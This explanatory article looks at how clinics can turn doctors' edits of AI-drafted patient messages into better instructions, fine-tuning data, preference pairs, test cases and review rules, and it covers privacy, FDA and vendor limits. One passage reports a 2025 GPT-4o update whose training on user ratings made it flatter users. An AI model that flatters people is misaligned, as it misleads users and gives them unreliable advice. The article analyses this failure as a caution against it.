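Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft said the drug might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A model trained on only the two versions might learn to ask about pregnancy whenever anyone feels sick. Adding a short reason, such as "rule out pregnancy before blaming the drug", would make the lesson clearer.

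To limit the doctor's work, the clinic can offer a list of five reasons (wrong fact, missing fact, unsafe advice, tone, clinic policy) and an optional comment. It also needs some details that the doctor doesn't have to enter. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes saving the prompt, the response, the model's name, the expert's identity and final decision, and an explanation of the model's output. It also proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each file separately, so that an auditor could detect later changes.

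The prompt matters most for the dizzy patient because it shows whether the model was given the second drug. If it was, the model overlooked the drug, and better instructions or training might help. If the software never passed that part of the record to the model, more training won't fix the problem, and the clinic should repair the connection.

### Turning corrections into a better model

#### New instructions

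The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. The clinic could tell it to list every current medicine in the record, including those from other clinics, before it answers a question about side effects. Staff can test the change on old messages in an afternoon and undo it if it makes other replies worse.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) followed 75 health workers at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The share of drafts they chose to use as a starting point rose from 12% to 20% as the instructions improved, with the clearest gains among physicians. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

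Doctors can use more drafts even if the drafts haven't improved, since a doctor can start from one that contains an error and leave it in. The time savings were also small. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median of 331 seconds for a reply that started from a draft and 355 seconds for one written from scratch. Time spent reading, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out this 24-second saving.

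The same logs also contained evidence for improvements unrelated to accuracy. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so drafting fewer replies could have saved staff more reading. Physicians preferred short drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, which is a reason to give the model different instructions for each group.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports mixed results at other hospitals. In a study by Afshar and colleagues, new instructions didn't change how often physicians used drafts, but they gave fewer drafts a thumbs-down. Yan and colleagues found that physicians accepted significantly more drafts after several rounds of revision.

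#### Fine-tuning on final replies

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Here each example would pair a patient's message and record with the reply the doctor finally sent. The model learns to imitate those replies, including their faults.

The same review describes how Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and real replies. Four doctors then rated answers to ten messages and preferred those from GPT-4, which had no such training. The model trained only on real replies scored worse than one also trained on 5,000 answers written by GPT-4, and the real replies from doctors scored poorly too. Ten messages are too few to settle the matter, but busy doctors write short, hurried replies, and a model trained on them may well produce similar ones.

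#### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same message, one marked as better. A review gate produces such pairs as a by-product, because the doctor's edited version is presumably better than the draft. Developers often train on them with a method called direct preference optimisation. If Δ₁ is how much training has raised the logarithm of the probability of the better reply, and Δ₀ is the same figure for the worse one, the method minimises

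−log σ(*β*(Δ₁ − Δ₀)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how strongly the training reacts to the difference.

When a model is trained to prefer a doctor's corrected reply over the original, it learns from everything she changed. If she added a second drug and also deleted "I'm so sorry to hear that", the model learns to be curt as well as to include the drug. A developer can avoid this by making the two versions identical except for the drug.

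Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They collected 146,000 conversations between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural American health system, used 144,000 for training and took their test data from the rest. They worked with clinicians to identify eight themes of a good reply, such as empathy, questions about symptoms, and advice on what to do if the patient gets worse.

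No clinician edited a draft in these tests. Clinicians wrote their own replies, and software estimated how much editing a model's draft would have needed to say the same things. If *m* sentences match, the clinician would have to add *a* sentences and delete *d*, and the estimated saving is

2*m* / (2*m* + *a* + *d*).

If the clinician's reply has five sentences and the draft has eight, two of which match, the clinician would add three sentences and delete six, so the saving is 4/13, or about 31%. The software agreed with human annotators on 96% of matching decisions in a check of only 50 examples.

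| Source of the draft | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Three small models, unadapted (average) | 16% |
| The same models, fine-tuned on real replies | 18% |
| The same models, also trained on preference pairs | 20% |
| Best small model trained on preference pairs | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instructions | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told about the eight themes | 26% |
| Another clinician's reply | 24% |

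These figures come from 100 partly synthetic messages, with the last row based on 40 of them. The 26% saving in editing is measured against having no draft, not against using a draft from an unadapted model. Adaptation raised Gemini's saving by three percentage points, but the same instructions lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 25% to 22%. The paper's other headline figure, a 33% improvement, is relative to unadapted models. For the small models, the saving rose from 16% to 20% on these messages and from 10% to 14% on a set of real ones.

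Dartmouth's more optimistic press article attributes the 26% saving to adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate. However, the models learned from many clinicians together, and Seegmiller and colleagues call for individual adaptation as future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guessed in the article that a draft would have a substantial benefit only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of it. A 26% saving still leaves roughly three quarters of the work. Labs have since released stronger models, which may do better.

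The preference pairs in this study didn't come from doctors' edits either. Another model made clean pairs like those described above by adding or removing one theme at a time from a reply. This seems to have worked well for teaching the models to ask questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models did so in 2% before any adaptation. Fine-tuning on real replies left the figure at 2%, but training on the pairs raised it to 29%. Fine-tuning may not have helped because hurried clinicians ask few questions in real messages, while those who wrote many of the test replies had time and a form with a separate box for each theme.

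#### New test cases

A correction is often more useful as a test than as a training example. The clinic can save the dizzy patient's message and record, with names removed, and note that a good reply must mention both drugs and ask her to come in that day. It then runs this case whenever someone changes the model or its instructions. The case has to stay out of the training data, or the model could pass by memorising the answer.

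Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into criteria for scoring new models, according to the company's account of its work on health. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes new test sets built around conversations in which the company's existing models weren't responding well. On the mental health set, the score for ChatGPT's default model rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 version to 0.926 for the October version.

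OpenAI had chosen cases that its models handled badly, so the first score was bound to be low and the rise exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use. On a test of short factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52% after the update. That difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to rerun old tests after fixing a new problem.

### Turning corrections into a better policy

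Sometimes the model follows a rule correctly, but the rule itself is at fault. Suppose the clinic lets the model give "routine advice about doses", and over three months it drafts 40 replies to patients who forgot a tablet. One doctor approves 18 of the 20 she reads, while another rejects 15 of 20. Their recorded reasons show that they disagree about whether telling someone to take a late tablet counts as changing a dose, so no amount of training can satisfy both. The clinic's senior doctor should decide that question, write the answer into the rule and give both colleagues a few examples.

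A near miss can justify adding a category to the routing rule. Suppose a random check finds a billing reply telling a patient who couldn't afford her tablets to take one every other day until her refund arrived. A pharmacist had already corrected the advice. The clinic doesn't review billing replies, and shouldn't start reviewing all of them, but it can hold for review any that mention how to take a medicine. One case is enough to justify this because the possible harm is severe and few billing replies will meet the condition.

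A record of harmless cases can justify reviewing only a sample of a category. If doctors have read 1,500 messages saying that a prescription is ready and changed only the tone, the clinic can switch to random checks of those messages, though the limits described earlier on what clean cases prove still apply. The clinic needs a recorded reason for each edit, because 300 edits for tone would otherwise look like 300 errors. A clean record doesn't override a law or a lab's policy, so a clinic that uses Claude must keep reviewing dose changes.

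#### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a lab built expert judgements into its rules. The company writes guides that describe good and bad responses to, for example, someone with signs of psychosis. Outside mental health experts review its definitions and policies, and the company then trains the model and measures the result. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed in ways such as writing ideal replies and rating the model's.

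OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The new text makes explicit that a model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to distress, and pay more attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

Clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, 42% fewer when users seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is good evidence that the model improved by the clinicians' standards. The evidence that the clinicians changed the policy is weaker, because OpenAI describes the new policy text as a clearer statement of longstanding goals and doesn't trace any line of it to a particular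 judgement.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later change, made because a request can look ordinary by itself but alarming after an earlier conversation. The company had a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when to create a note, how much earlier context was relevant and how long to use it. In separate tests of long single conversations, the company's updates improved its measure of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A clinic could make a similar change by showing its doctor a patient's recent messages alongside the latest one.

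OpenAI chose the tests in both cases. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that outside researchers tested ChatGPT Health with their own scenarios. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in more than half of the cases physicians judged to be emergencies. Crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones. The researchers tested a different product at a single point in time, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's. They do show why a deployer should also use test cases the developer didn't write.

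### How review data mislead

#### Labels only for reviewed drafts

If a clinic has doctors review every draft about medicines but releases most other drafts unreviewed, nearly all its labels (records of whether a draft was right) will concern medicines. A model retrained on those labels will improve mainly on drafts about medicines, where doctors' review was already protecting patients.

Random checks of released drafts supply the missing labels. Sachan and colleagues similarly include a small share of high-confidence cases in the sample that experts evaluate, though most are uncertain ones. The clinic must then weight the results. Suppose it holds 4,000 drafts for review in a month and finds 200 errors. It releases another 16,000, checks 2% of them (320) and finds 2 errors. Each checked draft represents 50 released drafts, so the released drafts contain an estimated 100 errors, and the estimated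 overall error rate is 300 in 20,000, or 1.5%. Without weighting, the rate would be 202 in 4,320, or 4.7%. The weighted estimate is still rough because the random sample contained only two errors.

#### Approval out of habit

Software usually saves an approved draft as a correct one, even if the doctor barely read it. Suppose the model writes 1,000 drafts for patients who take several medicines, and 60 of those drafts fail to account for an important drug. The doctor corrects 20 and approves the other 40, so the software saves 40 flawed drafts as correct.

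| | Really correct | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approved | 940 | 40 | 980 |
| Doctor corrected | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Only 4% of the approvals are wrong, but among the drafts that ignored a drug, reviewers approved twice as many as they corrected. A model trained on these reviews could learn that ignoring a drug is usually fine.

Correction data can make a worse model look better. Suppose a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewing doctor notices 20. A new version makes 80 errors in 1,000 outputs but writes more smoothly, and the doctor notices only 10. The recorded error rate falls from 2% to 1% while the true rate rises from 6% to 8%. A clinic that chose between the versions by counting corrections would pick the less accurate one.

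Whether a reviewer edits a draft also depends on the circumstances. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports how often nurses in Taiwan revised AI drafts of the notes they pass to the next shift. At one hospital, they revised about 67% of drafts on day shifts and 80% to 86% on overnight shifts. At another, the rate for night shifts fell from about 80% in October 2024 to about 60% in November. The drafts may have improved, or the nurses may have started to trust them more, but we can't tell which from revision rates alone.

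The clinic shouldn't treat every approval as a good training example. A second doctor can answer a random sample of the approved messages before seeing the approved replies, and the clinic can then use only the replies that pass this comparison as examples of good work. If the second doctor finds 4 errors in 100 approvals, the true error rate among all approvals is probably between 1% and 10%. The clinic can also leave out approvals made too quickly for the doctor to have read the draft, and those from doctors who miss many planted errors. It must remove the planted drafts too, or the model will be trained on their deliberate mistakes.

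In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users too much. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it rewarded in training. These ratings are often useful, but people also like flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI said the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the problem in check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users had rated it well. It later withdrew the update. A doctor who approves pleasant, plausible drafts can reinforce much the same behavior in a model.

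#### Experts who disagree

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses on mental health agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two experts who each called half of the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.5). A model trained on one expert's labels can't be expected to satisfy another expert much more often than the two experts agree with each other.

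Clinicians differ even more in what they write. In the Dartmouth study, using one clinician's reply as a draft would have saved another only 24% of the editing. Some clinicians left out advice on what to do if symptoms got worse, because they thought it burdened patients more than it helped them.

The clinic should treat disagreements about style and safety differently. Each doctor can have her own settings for length and warmth. For a serious error, a second doctor should label the case without seeing the first doctor's verdict, and if the two differ, a third should decide. If the third doctor also finds the case hard, the clinic may need a clearer rule before more labels, and averaging the verdicts would hide that need.

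#### Reviewers' mistakes

A reviewer's edit can make a draft worse, and a model trained on that edit will learn the mistake. The g-AMIE reviewers' edits improved 4 diagnoses and worsened 13. If Google had made preference pairs from these edits, more than three quarters of the pairs would have trained the model to prefer the worse diagnosis.

One safeguard is to show another doctor both versions in random order, without revealing which came from the model. The clinic uses an edit for training only if that doctor also prefers it. This takes time, so the clinic can limit it to edits that change a fact, a diagnosis or advice. Where possible, it should check edits against objective evidence, such as a later blood test that shows whether the draft or the edit was right. A retrained model must also pass the saved test cases before the clinic uses it.

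### Limits on reusing corrections

The lab that made the model may never learn from the dizzy patient's case. OpenAI promises in its business terms not to use its business customers' content to develop or improve its services. This protects patients and trade secrets, but a clinic can't assume its corrections will lead to a better model. The clinic or its software supplier has to make the improvements itself or agree separately to share the data.

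#### Patient confidentiality

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, generally allows a clinic to use its patients' records to assess and improve its own care. A software company that handles the records for the clinic may use them only as the law and its contract with the clinic allow. It can't simply add the patient's message to the training data for a product it sells to other clinics.

The restrictions no longer apply once the data can't reasonably identify anyone. The clinic can remove a fixed list of identifiers, such as names, full dates and phone numbers, or have an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. Free text makes this difficult because patients may include details that identify them without their names. For example, a patient may write that she fainted during her speech at the town's anniversary dinner, which identifies her to many people in town. A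 fine-tuned model may also repeat fragments of its training data.

Seegmiller and colleagues kept all the real messages on a secure server and ran their small models there. They gave the commercial models only messages that were partly synthetic, paired with records stripped of identifying details. A clinic can similarly train on its own servers and share only invented cases that reproduce the error. For example, a developer can teach a model about a second blood pressure drug using just the two drugs and the symptom, without the patient's message.

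#### Changes to medical devices

If the drafting tool counts as a medical device in the United States, its maker can't always retrain it as new corrections arrive. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A 2022 law lets the maker ask the agency to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks.

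Such a plan might let the maker retrain the tool every three months on corrected drafts, provided that each version passes 500 fixed test cases and does no worse for older patients. It wouldn't let the maker turn a tool that drafts replies into one that prescribes new drugs. The plan makes slow, predictable improvement easier but helps less with errors nobody foresaw. When one occurs, the clinic can still change its routing rule the same day and hold every affected draft, because that doesn't require a new model version.

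#### OpenAI's ban on training substitutes

OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 prohibits customers from using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers labels, rankings, preferences and corrections as well as text. It applies even if another company trains the model or the customer originally collected the outputs for evaluation. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

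Suppose the clinic drafts replies with an OpenAI model and wants to replace it with a small model on its own server. Training the replacement on preference pairs made from the drafts and the doctor's edits would appear to break the rule, because those pairs contain OpenAI's output. A reply that the doctor wrote from scratch looks safer. Most edited replies fall between the two, and the policy doesn't specify how much of the draft has to remain for the rule to apply. Liu and colleagues' method of adding 5,000 GPT-4 answers to the training data would also be hard to reconcile with the rule if the new model were meant to replace GPT-4.

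Under the ban, the clinic can still use its corrections to rewrite its instructions, revise its routing rule and build test cases, because OpenAI allows evaluation and product development within these limits. A small model that only predicts which drafts need review probably isn't a substitute for a model that writes them, but the clinic should get that confirmed in its contract. The contract can also permit exceptions to the ban. If the clinic expects to change suppliers, it should record which sentences the model wrote and which the doctor wrote, since nobody will be able to separate them reliably later.
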